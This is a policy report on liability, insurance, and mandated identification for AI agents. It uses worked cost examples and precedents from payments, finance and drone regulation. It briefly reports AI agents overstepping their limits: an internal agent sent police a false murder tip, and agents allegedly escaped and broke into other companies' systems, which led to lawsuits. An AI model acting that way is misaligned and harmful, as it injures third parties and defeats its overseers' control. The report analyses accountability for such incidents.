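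Users might prefer the deductible. With full cover nobody checks, so the premium has to be £4 an order to cover the losses. With a £40 deductible everyone checks, and the premium falls to 60p. The total is then £2 an order, including £1 for the time spent checking and an average of 40p in deductibles. But users will choose the deductible only if they realise how much checking saves them, and a £40 charge for someone else's software fault will feel unfair.

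The user's deductible gives the developer little incentive to prevent mistakes. Chan and colleagues worry that developers will also put less effort into oversight if rollbacks are easily available. One remedy would be to charge developers a premium that rises with the share of their agents' orders that users reverse. A developer could then save money by having its agent ask the user "Did you mean 400?" before paying. Chan and colleagues also ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on an agent's reliability, which would give developers a similar incentive.

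Services can also reduce the need for rollbacks. Loosemore recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible, and a way to undo what an agent has done. These limits apply to the action, whoever is behind it, so they cover agents that a service cannot recognise. He sees early payment schemes as evidence that signed instructions and proper records can work together, but does not yet know whether the approach will suit benefits, health or housing.

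### Card disputes as a precedent

Governments have sometimes supported reversals despite merchants' reluctance. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, an American credit-card customer can dispute a billing error in writing within 60 days after the card issuer sends the first statement that shows it. The issuer must investigate and cannot collect the disputed amount while it does so. Federal law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Chan and colleagues cite the right to dispute fraudulent card transactions as a precedent for government support of rollbacks when the benefits outweigh the costs to merchants.

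If only one pottery let agents' owners reverse their orders freely, it would attract the most careless buyers, while its competitors kept the careful ones. Requiring every shop that takes cards to accept disputes avoids this problem, because no shop can gain an advantage by refusing.

The law also gives the job of recovering the money to a company that can do it. The café owner has no control over the pottery's bank account, but the card issuer can seek the money back through the card network. The issuer may have to absorb losses it cannot recover, so it has a reason to detect fraud early.

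The mug order may not qualify, though, because the café owner gave the agent a card and asked it to buy mugs. This looks more like a mistake by an authorised buyer than like theft. The new payment protocols could weaken or strengthen the owner's position, depending on the instructions in the signed record. "Buy mugs" alone would help the pottery show that the owner had approved the purchase, while "up to forty" would help the owner show that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

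## What liability rules do to the choice to be traceable

The café owner can dispute a card payment because the card issuer is easy to find and has money. The bookseller whose website went offline would have to discover that an agent caused the outage, find out who ran it, and hope that person could pay. In the adoption model, the law largely determines both E, the liability a deployer takes on by making itself easier to find, and M, the legal penalty it avoids by doing so.

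### How liability encourages care, and when it fails

Economists value liability as a way to prevent harm as well as to compensate for it. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing £100,000 of damage, and precautions costing £500 would cut the chance to 0.5%. The precautions would prevent £1,500 of expected harm, so they are worth taking. A deployer who always has to pay for the damage has a reason to take them, because they reduce its expected costs from £2,000 to £1,000 (£500 for precautions and £500 in damages).

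Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how this reasoning breaks down. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the adoption model, a party chooses the spending on care, s, that minimises

**s + p(s) × q × min(h, a)**

Here p(s) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that the victim sues, h is the harm and a is the party's assets. Society wants the party to minimise s + p(s) × h. The party's own objective matches society's only if victims always sue and the party can always pay.

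In the example, suppose that victims sue whenever they can trace the deployer.

| Chance that a victim traces the deployer | Deployer's cost without precautions | Deployer's cost with precautions | Expected harm after the cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £2,000 | £1,000 | £500 |
| 50% | £1,000 | £750 | £500 |
| 25% | £500 | £625 | £2,000 |
| 10% | £200 | £550 | £2,000 |

Precautions are no longer worthwhile for the deployer once its chance of being traced falls below one third. At 10%, the deployer skips them and expects to pay £200, while the expected harm to victims is still £2,000.

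Lack of money has a similar effect. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. A deployer with £20,000 who is certain to face a claim expects to lose £400 without precautions and £600 with them, so it skips them too. Precautions would be worthwhile only if it had at least about £33,000 to lose.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, explain why injurers who are hard to trace and injurers who cannot pay in full need separate treatment. A low chance of tracing reduces every expected payment by the same proportion, while limited assets cap what the injurer can pay. Courts can correct for a low chance of tracing by awarding higher damages against the few injurers they catch. If the chance is 10%, damages would have to be ten times the harm. But a deployer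 with £20,000 can pay no more than that, whether the award is £100,000 or £1 million.

The chance of tracing harm to an agent can be very low. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes an internal Anthropic agent that tried to fill in American visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic told the governments involved months later, apparently after finding the incidents in its own logs. The incidents did little damage, but they suggest that a victim may not know an agent was involved.

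Even a victim who finds the deployer may not sue. If the pottery lost £300 in sales and a claim would cost £1,000 in time and fees, it probably won't bring one. Harms this small therefore give deployers little legal reason to take care or to hide.

### When only traceable deployers pay

Deployers can partly choose their chance of being traced, which this report has so far treated as fixed. If the café owner attaches an identity to the agent and victims can then always trace it, the owner expects to pay £1,000. If the owner leaves the identity off and the chance of tracing is 10%, the owner expects to pay £200. Liability therefore gives the owner an incentive to be hard to trace, since doing so saves an expected £800.

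That £800 is E. If one point in the adoption model is worth £400, E is again 2, so the deployer's threshold is 80%. Even an owner who would take precautions anyway saves £450 by remaining hard to trace.

Raising damages for everyone would strengthen the incentive to hide. If courts doubled them, the traceable owner would expect to pay £1,500 and the hidden owner £400, so the saving from hiding would grow to £1,100. The hidden owner still would not take precautions.

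The figures above assume *strict liability*, under which the injurer pays regardless of how careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A traceable owner who takes the precautions under this rule pays £500 for them and no damages, which reduces the reward for hiding to £300 but leaves the victims of any remaining accidents without compensation.

The advantage of negligence is also smaller if courts ask whether carelessness caused the particular accident, because a careless deployer can then avoid paying for accidents that would have happened anyway. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that the negligence rule then does no better than strict liability at inducing care from injurers who may escape suit. In this example, the hidden owner would again take precautions only if the chance of being sued were at least one-third.

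The next table compares several rules, assuming that victims always trace identified deployers and trace the rest 10% of the time. It also assumes that deployers can pay whatever courts award.

| Rule | Cost to an identified deployer | Cost to an unidentified deployer | Share of websites that must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | £1,000 | £200 | 80% |
| Half damages for identified deployers who take precautions | £750 | £200 | 68% |
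| Negligence | £500 | £200 | 55% |
| Ten times the damages, for unidentified deployers only | £1,000 | £1,000 | 40% |
| Vendor pays when victims cannot find the deployer, and charges unidentified customers for the risk | £1,000 | £2,000 | 0% |

Reducing what identified deployers pay somewhat weakens the incentive to hide, but cannot remove it as long as they have to take precautions, because the precautions alone cost £500 and a careless, hidden deployer expects to pay only £200. Removing the incentive also requires making anonymity more expensive.

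### Making the vendor or host pay

If a model vendor had to pay whenever victims could not find its customer, a careless, unidentified customer would cost it £1,800 a year in expected damages. The vendor would want to identify the customer or charge enough to cover the risk. A surcharge of £1,800 would make identification worthwhile for the customer even if no website ever read an ID.

Shavell considers this kind of extended liability useful to the extent that the third party has assets at stake and can control the injurer. A large model vendor has the assets and can suspend an account, but it has less control over the harm itself because it sees only the calls to its model. It could still slow down an agent after a credible complaint, or ask customers to set spending limits.

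The rule works only if the victim can find the vendor. The pottery doesn't know which company's model the agent used, so lawmakers would probably need to make vendors answer tracing requests, such as the log searches that Chocron and colleagues propose. A hosting company is often easier to find because the requests come from its network addresses. It can disconnect a server, but it knows even less about the agent's instructions. If the agent runs on a home computer, the nearest equivalent is an internet provider, and making that company pay for 400 mugs would be harsh.

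The most likely harm from vendor liability is that vendors will collect too much personal data. A vendor that stands to lose £1,800 on a customer may demand a passport and business records, and keep them for years, when a verified payment account would be enough. Everyone who uses an agent to research an illness or look for a new job would have to hand over the same documents. Even Flanagan, who worries about agents exposing their users, calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent.

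Lawmakers could limit this data collection by ending the vendor's liability once it identifies the deployer or an insurer who can pay. The vendor would then gain nothing by collecting more. Lawmakers could also set a deletion date that leaves enough time for claims.

Deployers might also leave vendors that check identities and run models at home instead. If staying would raise a careless deployer's costs from £200 to £1,000, leaving saves money as long as running the model at home costs less than £800 extra. The café owner probably wouldn't bother, but someone running a profitable scam would. A strict rule could therefore improve the behaviour of vendors' remaining customers while moving the worst agents to computers where no vendor has logs.

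### Presuming fault when records are missing

An agent's logs may show whether the company that deployed it set a spending limit or ignored a warning. If the company expects the logs to prove it was careless, it has a reason to get rid of them. Suppose the victim would certainly win £100,000 in damages with the logs, but would have only a 40% chance of winning that amount without them. Getting rid of the logs would save the company an expected £60,000. If the court presumes fault when records are missing, the company saves nothing by getting rid of them.

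The presumption influences companies that expect to end up in court, especially developers with a reputation and assets. It encourages them to keep everything in case a court later asks for it, which takes storage and reduces their users' privacy somewhat. A volunteer who runs a small agent and didn't know what to record could also lose a case about harm the agent didn't cause.

A presumption could even discourage identification, because it helps victims win against defendants they have already found. This raises E for traceable deployers and has little effect on those nobody can find. The presumption would work better if the court also presumed fault when a deployer had deliberately left its agent unidentified. That would raise M, although it would penalise people with good reasons for privacy unless they could identify themselves to a trusted intermediary instead.

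### Safe harbours for adopters

A *safe harbour* protects a company from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, complying with safety standards should sometimes rule out tort claims and sometimes only reduce the penalty. A *tort* is a civil wrong, such as carelessly damaging someone's property. Their argument applies to developers who would build useful agents but fear unpredictable lawsuits.

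If identification alone gave the café owner full immunity, the owner would have no legal reason to spend £500 on precautions. Expected harm would stay at £2,000, and victims could identify the owner but not claim damages. A partial discount on damages could also remove the incentive to take precautions if it were too large. In the example, precautions are worthwhile for the owner only if the owner still has to pay at least a third of the damages.

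A better design would require both identification and suitable precautions, but someone has to check both. TRUSTe's experience suggests that a certifier paid by the companies it approves may check too little. Standards can also become outdated, and a company with a guaranteed defence has little reason to do more than the standards require.

Developers would find a safe harbour more attractive than the other rules, so it may be easier to pass. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in June 2025, would give AI developers conditional immunity from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their systems work. This information could help professionals judge the product, but outsiders could not use it to tell whose agent caused an incident.

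### Compulsory insurance

Insurance addresses the problem of deployers that cannot pay. In the example, an insurer that could see the precautions might charge £500 to a deployer that took them and £2,000 to one that did not. Even a deployer with few assets would then take the precautions.

Shavell finds that compulsory full insurance backfires when insurers can't observe care. The deployer then takes no precautions, which is the same moral hazard as with free rollbacks. Without insurance, it would at least have had its own savings at risk. Insurers may be able to observe more about agents than about many other risks, since software can report its spending limits and approval settings. But they would have trouble telling whether the café owner reads each approval request or clicks "yes" every time.

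Insurance also costs too much for some people who would do little harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, notes that such requirements can wrongly keep people with few assets out of an activity. A student who runs an agent to sort lecture notes should not need the same cover as a company whose agents place thousands of orders. An insurance requirement could start with agents that spend money or send large numbers of requests.

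A deployer who is hard to trace can ignore the insurance requirement, just as some drivers do. Agents would therefore need to carry proof of cover. This could help protect privacy, because an agent could show a policy number without naming its deployer. The pottery would claim from the insurer, and only the insurer would need to know who the café owner was.

Vendors and insurers could pay into a fund for victims of uninsured agents, like those some American states set up for victims of uninsured drivers. The fund would compensate the bookseller even if nobody found the deployer. But it would give that deployer no reason to be careful, and careful customers would help pay for the damage through higher prices.

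### The 2015 shift to chip cards

American card networks have used liability to spread a security technology. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a payment card usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy in a shop. Criminals could copy a card's magnetic stripe because it holds the same data for every purchase, whereas a chip produces a new code each time.

From 1 October 2015, the networks assigned the loss from counterfeit cards to whichever side, the bank or the shop, had not adopted chips. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe, the shop generally paid.

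Visa reported that fewer than 400,000 merchant locations in the United States accepted chip cards in September 2015, and that about three million did by the end of 2018. It also reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip readers fell by about three-quarters in roughly two years.

The rule punished delay and also helped to solve the coordination problem. A shop without a chip reader was liable only when the card had a chip, so each chip card a bank issued gave shops another reason to buy readers. In terms of the adoption model, M for one side rose as the other side joined.

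The speed of adoption fits the incentives the rule created, but the figures do not show how much of the change the rule caused. Banks had already begun to issue chip cards, and a large theft of card data from Target in 2013 had given shops another reason to upgrade.

Criminals soon committed more fraud online, where chip readers don't help. According to the Federal Reserve's payments study, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose by more, from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Growth in online shopping probably accounts for some of that increase. Petrol stations were also vulnerable, because the networks repeatedly postponed the deadline for pumps, from 2017 to 2021.

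Some merchants sued in 2016 because they had to pay for counterfeit fraud while they waited for someone to certify their systems. They complained that they had already bought chip readers but could not use them until then. A similar liability rule for agents could be unfair to developers who sign their requests but are still waiting for a gatekeeper's approval.

The chip-card rule was also easier to enforce than a liability rule for agents would be, because every shop and bank was already part of a system of contracts through which the card networks could collect the money. The pottery has no contract with someone who runs an agent and its model at home. If a new liability rule leads people to run their agents this way, the harm could shift with them, as card fraud shifted after the chip-card rule.

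### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. It applies to products that companies release or start using after 8 December 2026, a date set by a correction in May 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

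Some countries will be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, although public consultation on the draft had ended on 12 November.

The manufacturer of an AI agent will usually be its developer, but a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts. A victim therefore has to identify the product but not necessarily the person who ran it. This would help if the café owner had left the agent unidentified.

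However, the directive covers only certain harms to individuals: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this leaves out lost money. It also reports that on 13 October JPMorgan Chase, the American bank, warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details.

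| Harm by a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The agent buys 400 mugs instead of 40 | No, because the café owner loses only money |
| The pottery loses sales while its website is slow | No, for the same reason |
| The agent deletes the café's accounts | No, because the data are for work |
| The agent deletes the owner's family photographs | Yes |

The directive therefore changes little for the harms shopping agents are most likely to cause, which still fall under national contract and negligence law.

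Its rules on evidence could influence record-keeping more. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court must be able to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use, or when the product did not meet a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or its role in the harm is likely. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

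The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that never recorded what its agent did could argue that it has nothing to disclose. The court might still help the claimant because the case is so hard to prove, but that is less certain. A rule aimed at agents would have to specify which records developers must keep.

The directive already uses the kind of fallback liability described for vendors. If a victim cannot identify a liable company in the EU, they can ask the distributor that sold the product to name one. The distributor becomes liable if it does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month. Some online marketplaces face the same rule. This gives these businesses a reason to record where their products come from, but it does not require anyone to find the deployer. It also helps less with free software, because the directive exempts open-source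 software that people develop or supply outside a business.

Victims generally have three years to start a case, counted from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A developer therefore can't use up those three years by staying hidden. Victims must also start most claims within ten years of the product's release.

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022, specifically on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October, socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Centre-right members replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. One green member wanted the law to cover testing and development as well as finished products. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando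 Benifei, a socialist member, about the same gap and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system.

The attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, shows why testing matters. The new product liability rules would not have given Hugging Face a claim, because they compensate only individuals.

### American cases and proposals

The United States has no general federal law on who pays for harm by AI agents, so courts mostly apply older rules. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't set how damages are divided between developer and deployer. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit treated a shopping agent as its user's tool, but only for the purposes of hacking law.

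Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that by September OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question. *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the state filed its suit on 16 November, alleging that poor safeguards let OpenAI's agents escape and break into other companies' systems.

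Developers whose agents leave fewer clues may notice that these lawsuits followed OpenAI's public admission, which gives them another reason to keep quiet.

In September 2025, two senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective ones. Like the European directive, it would make finding the deployer less important.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that American courts already have a suitable doctrine. People who carry out unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, are strictly liable for the harm they cause, even if they are careful. Porcaro would apply this to advanced AI because some of its risk to digital infrastructure can't be eliminated. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also floated a liability framework for companies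 whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Kahn reports growing support for strict liability but warns that it might not work and could hold back open-source AI. Strict liability might also lead AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. A vendor that has to pay for whatever customers do with its model may prefer to offer the finished service itself so that it can control the risk.

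Strict liability seems to suit the largest developers best. They have enough money for the threat of damages to matter, and a serious attack will draw enough investigators to have a good chance of being traced. It is less suitable for the pottery's slow website, where neither condition is likely to hold unless a vendor or insurer backs the deployer.

A negligence rule would need a clearer idea of what each party should do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, model hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This division is sensible because each party can only fix its own part, though OpenAI, as a developer, also has an interest in spreading legal duties across the other three groups. Courts would still have to decide what to do when a weak password and a badly designed agent jointly cause a breach.

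Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, objects that corporate liability does not cover agents with no owner, and proposes a credit system for AI. As with gatekeepers' lists, a poor credit record would matter only if an agent could not start again under a new identity. An ownerless agent still needs a computer to run on, and if it rents one, the hosting company may be the only party a victim can find.

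## Mandates, and whether to impose them before harms accumulate

Under any of these liability rules, a deployer can still decide that staying anonymous is worth the risk. A *mandate* removes that choice by legally requiring deployers to use an attribution or remediation system, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

| What the law requires | Who would have to comply | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
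| An identifier on each agent | Deployers or developers | Agents whose owners ignore the rule |
| Records of what agents did | Developers and model vendors | Agents that people build and run entirely at home |
| Incident reports | Developers and model vendors | Harm that these companies never notice |
| Acceptance of other companies' identifiers | Large websites, traffic filters and payment companies | Agents that carry no identifier |

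In the adoption model, requiring large retailers to admit any identified agent that behaves properly might cut D, the deployer's loss from being blocked or charged once recognised, from 7 to 3. The share of websites that must check would then fall from an impossible 200% to 40%, even with no penalty for staying anonymous. Amazon would object, with some reason, to serving agents it doesn't want.

### Who should have the duty

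Requiring deployers to identify their agents is the most obvious mandate and probably the weakest. Suppose identifying an agent costs its deployer 2 points, adds 2 in liability and brings no benefit because no websites check. The expected fine for staying anonymous (M) would have to exceed 4 points, or £1,600 at the £400 a point used in the liability example. If the regulator catches one unidentified agent in ten, the fine itself would have to exceed £16,000, which is a large penalty for a small deployer, such as a café owner, who missed a setting.

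A duty on counterparties can work without catching deployers. If payment companies had to refuse orders from unidentified agents, every checkout built for agents would check their identity. The penalty for staying anonymous (U) would be losing everything the agent could have bought there. Even with D at 7 and the same extra liability, identifying the agent would be worthwhile once U passed 3.

Requiring model vendors to identify their customers would also cover agents that never buy anything. A regulator would have to supervise a fairly small number of companies instead of millions of deployers.

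The vendor's duty does not cover models that people run at home, and an agent can avoid the payment rule by typing a card number into a checkout page meant for people. If the law required the pottery to refuse every unidentified agent, the pottery would first have to tell agents from people. The surest way to do that is to make people identify themselves too, which seems a heavy burden to impose to stop a few bad agents.

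### The Legal Entity Identifier

Finance has already tried a counterparty duty. The 2008 crisis showed how hard it was to identify the parties to financial deals across borders, according to the *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators. In 2011 the G20 group of large economies backed the creation of the *Legal Entity Identifier* (LEI), a 20-character code for a company, fund or other organisation. Anyone can look up the name and address behind a code for free.

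Markets Media, a financial news site, put the number of legal entity identifiers (LEIs) at just over 500,000 before MiFID II, a set of EU trading rules, took effect on 3 January 2018. Under those rules, an investment firm cannot carry out a trade that it has to report if the client has no LEI, according to *Reporting obligation under MiFIR, MAR and EMIR*, guidance from Germany's financial regulator, BaFin.

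Organisations obtained nearly 400,000 new legal entity identifiers (LEIs) in the last three months of 2017 and another 167,353 in the next three, according to Markets Media's *LEI Issuance to Continue to Rise*. The head of the foundation that oversees LEIs said MiFID II was the main cause. Hyman's *Esma's LEI Xmas Extension* reports that the total had passed a million by the deadline but was still far short of the number the rules called for.

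Two weeks before the deadline, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, therefore allowed a six-month grace period. A firm could trade for a client without an LEI if it first collected the documents it needed to apply for one on the client's behalf. This kept markets open and gave the paperwork to firms that knew how to do it. Coverage then rose enough for ESMA to let the grace period end on time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018).

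The mandate worked well where it applied. The FSB found that by 2019, in most of the countries it reviewed, LEIs identified the reporting party for close to 100% of privately negotiated derivatives, by value. But only 2% to 7% of eligible organisations in Canada, the EU and the United States had an LEI, and the share was much lower elsewhere. The FSB judged this too low for voluntary adoption to take over. Growth then slowed, with the number of codes rising from about 1.2 million in 2018 to just under 1.8 million a few years later, according to DTCC's *Why the LEI Is Important for Firms in Asia*. A mandate can therefore raise adoption in one market without raising it enough elsewhere for voluntary adoption to take over.

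Getting an LEI was also easier than keeping it current. Holders are supposed to confirm their details and pay a fee each year. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, reported that 26% of all LEIs had lapsed, often because the rules required financial firms, but not their clients, to renew. The FSB puts the lapse rate below 1% among parties to derivatives contracts, whom the EU requires to renew.

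But factors other than the law also affect renewal. Japan's renewal rate was 92% even though its rules did not require anyone to get an LEI, while the rate in the United States, which had several mandates, was 46%. Agent IDs could go out of date in the same way, leaving the pottery with the address of a café that closed last year.

The FSB also heard complaints about who paid. In almost all countries, an organisation could get an LEI for $65 or less and renew it each year for $50 or less, though some issuers charged up to about $220 for a new LEI and $125 for a renewal. Regulators and some large banks gained the most and contributed little, while the organisations that paid these fees, many of them small, saw few benefits. Even so, several financial institutions and trade associations asked regulators to make LEIs compulsory. The adoption model would predict such requests from companies that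 gain once everyone joins but can't make everyone join.

### Remote ID for drones

*Remote ID*, an American identification rule for drones, has a worse record. The FAA, the aviation regulator, issued it in January 2021. The rule generally requires a drone to broadcast its identity and location over a short-range radio signal such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The FAA calls this a digital licence plate. It keeps the register of owners private, so it should be possible to trace a drone without publicly naming its owner.

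Many drone owners have not complied. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA’s Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) summarises research that used radio sensors to record more than 6,000 flights. Barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting. The sensors picked up signals reliably within a mile but almost never beyond ten miles.

Owners can attach a separate transmitter to a drone that lacks approved built-in Remote ID, but Rupprecht Law's *Remote ID Compliance Research* found that very few had done so. It counted 4,612 registered drones that appeared not to comply, about 62% of the total from the four manufacturers it covered. This is one law firm's count and covers a small part of the market, but it suggests that a duty on manufacturers brings more drones into compliance than a duty on owners. The firm also complains that manufacturers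 who pay to comply have to compete with others who don't.

The police could make little use of the broadcasts either. *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the state, local and tribal police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID. The GAO spoke to a small group of police and industry bodies, which it did not select as a representative sample. Police need data from the FAA's register to identify a drone's owner from its broadcast. More than three years after the rule, the FAA was building a way to supply that data quickly and the Department of Homeland Security was building an app to go with it, but neither had a timetable. Both agencies accepted the GAO's recommendations.

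An agent ID law could fail in two ways. Deployers might ignore it, or anyone trying to trace an agent that does carry an ID might have nobody to ask. An ID, like a number plate, is useful only if someone answers requests to look it up.

The consequences of not complying may explain much of the difference between the two mandates, since a client cannot trade without an LEI but a drone can still fly without Remote ID. The comparison is imperfect because LEI applicants were organisations with banks or brokers to remind them, while many drone owners are hobbyists. An ID rule for AI agents is more like the LEI if agents without an ID are refused at checkout, and more like Remote ID if the rule is enforced only against deployers.

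### China's identity system

China has built more public infrastructure for identifying agents than the EU or the United States, but its system appears to be voluntary. In June 2026 its market regulator released national standards for connecting agents. The standards were meant to create one identity framework for all agents, Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. A registration service would check each agent, give it a unique code and issue credentials that the service could later suspend or revoke. Agents would authenticate each other before interacting, according to *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), an explanation from China's industry ministry, MIIT.

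In *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, Ma describes these standards as guiding technical documents, a category below China's full national standards. Official pressure may still make them hard to ignore. Ma reports that in May, three government bodies called for stronger implementation of key agent standards, including those for connecting agents.

A separate system links agents to verified people and organisations. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, explain how it works for an individual:

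1. The person proves their identity once, including a face check, to a service that the Ministry of Public Security runs.
2. The ministry sends the State Information Center, another government body, a reference number in place of the person's name.
3. The center links that number to the agent's public key and issues a credential.
4. The agent uses the credential to prove to a website that a verified person is behind it, without showing who.

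To find that person, a legal authority has to get the reference number from the center and then have the ministry match it to a name. Neither the center nor the ministry can identify the person alone. He and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that both belong to the same state. The mathematics does not prevent an improper search if the state orders both to cooperate.

The design would suit someone who mainly wants to hide from shops and advertisers, but not someone who fears the government. Several people who work for organisations that run the system co-wrote the paper, so an outside assessment would be useful.

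He and colleagues state that no law requires anyone to link an agent through the system. They describe the system as built and in internal testing, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. They give no figures on use, and it is unclear whether the launch took place on time.

The system could become compulsory in practice without a new law. Websites can demand the credential, and as more do, running an agent without one becomes harder. The government could raise the share of counterparties that check (y in the adoption model) by demanding the credential on the many services it controls.

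### Duties in Europe and the United States

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, doesn't extend to disclosing the person or company behind the AI. If a café owner's agent emailed a potter about glazes, the potter should learn that an AI wrote the message, but the agent wouldn't have to disclose whose AI it was. If the same agent reloaded the potter's stock page thousands of times, the duty probably wouldn't apply, because the agent would be interacting with a server rather than a person.

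Two American states have passed laws requiring incident reports from developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These laws are aimed at catastrophes, and California's definition of an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. A slow website at a pottery falls far short of that definition. Arnold and Llerena think even the Hugging Face intrusion arguably fell outside state reporting law.

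Federal work on agent identity is voluntary and at an early stage. In the 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US standards agency NIST asked basic questions, such as what information is essential for identifying an agent. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST's proposed project would study how to trace an agent's action to the person who delegated the task, using existing login and permission standards where possible.

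The concept paper came out in February and drew more than 600 formal responses. According to the conference talk description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the project was still only planned in November. Despite the interest, the United States does not yet have a finished federal design that a law could require.

In October, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a list of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It covers incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions it was not instructed to take. The practices include keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. Most of the steps that Hugging Face needed from OpenAI are on this list, but a company can skip them without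 breaking any rule.

### The case for waiting

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma that applies well to agents. A technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, changing it is slow and expensive.

Chan favors waiting for now. He thinks the government is clearly needed for only one task, providing a way to verify official IDs so that a business's agent can prove who it represents. Otherwise he recommends monitoring. Consumer protection agencies could test new agents to see whether users can control them and whether websites and protocols treat them fairly, while other agencies track where businesses and critical infrastructure use them. He also thinks it could be worthwhile to bring companies together to develop standards, even if they would probably manage without help.

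He urges caution because governments may lack the technical skill to build these systems, lobbying may distort them, and people may avoid a government system for fear of surveillance or censorship. He would still consider regulation if private systems turned out to be insecure, unfair or incompatible.

By that test, the case for intervention is now somewhat stronger. Chan saw no evidence of favouritism or incompatibility. The rival schemes for delegated permission are some evidence of incompatibility, though a few competing drafts are normal in a young field. There is still little evidence of favouritism.

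Unsettled standards are a stronger reason to wait. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) was still setting out design principles for NIST in late October. Web Bot Auth is also still a draft, and a law that mandated its 2025 version would have locked in an address format that the current draft has replaced.

An early mandate risks *lock-in*, in which people keep using an inferior system because too many others depend on it. The FAA's Remote ID rule for drones may be an example. The FAA first proposed that drones both broadcast their position and send it over the internet, then dropped the internet requirement because of unexpected difficulties. Commercial operators told the GAO that broadcasts alone are not good enough for managing drone traffic. The FAA expected companies to develop the internet version anyway, but an industry group said few were willing to do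 so alongside the compulsory broadcasts, partly because the signals could interfere.

### The case for acting early

Supporters of earlier action don't all want the same law. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, includes traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. This supports some kind of pressure, but not necessarily a mandate. Chan is one of the document's more than 100 contributors, so the two sides are closer than they may appear. OpenAI goes further than the Consensus by proposing legal security duties for everyone from developers to users.

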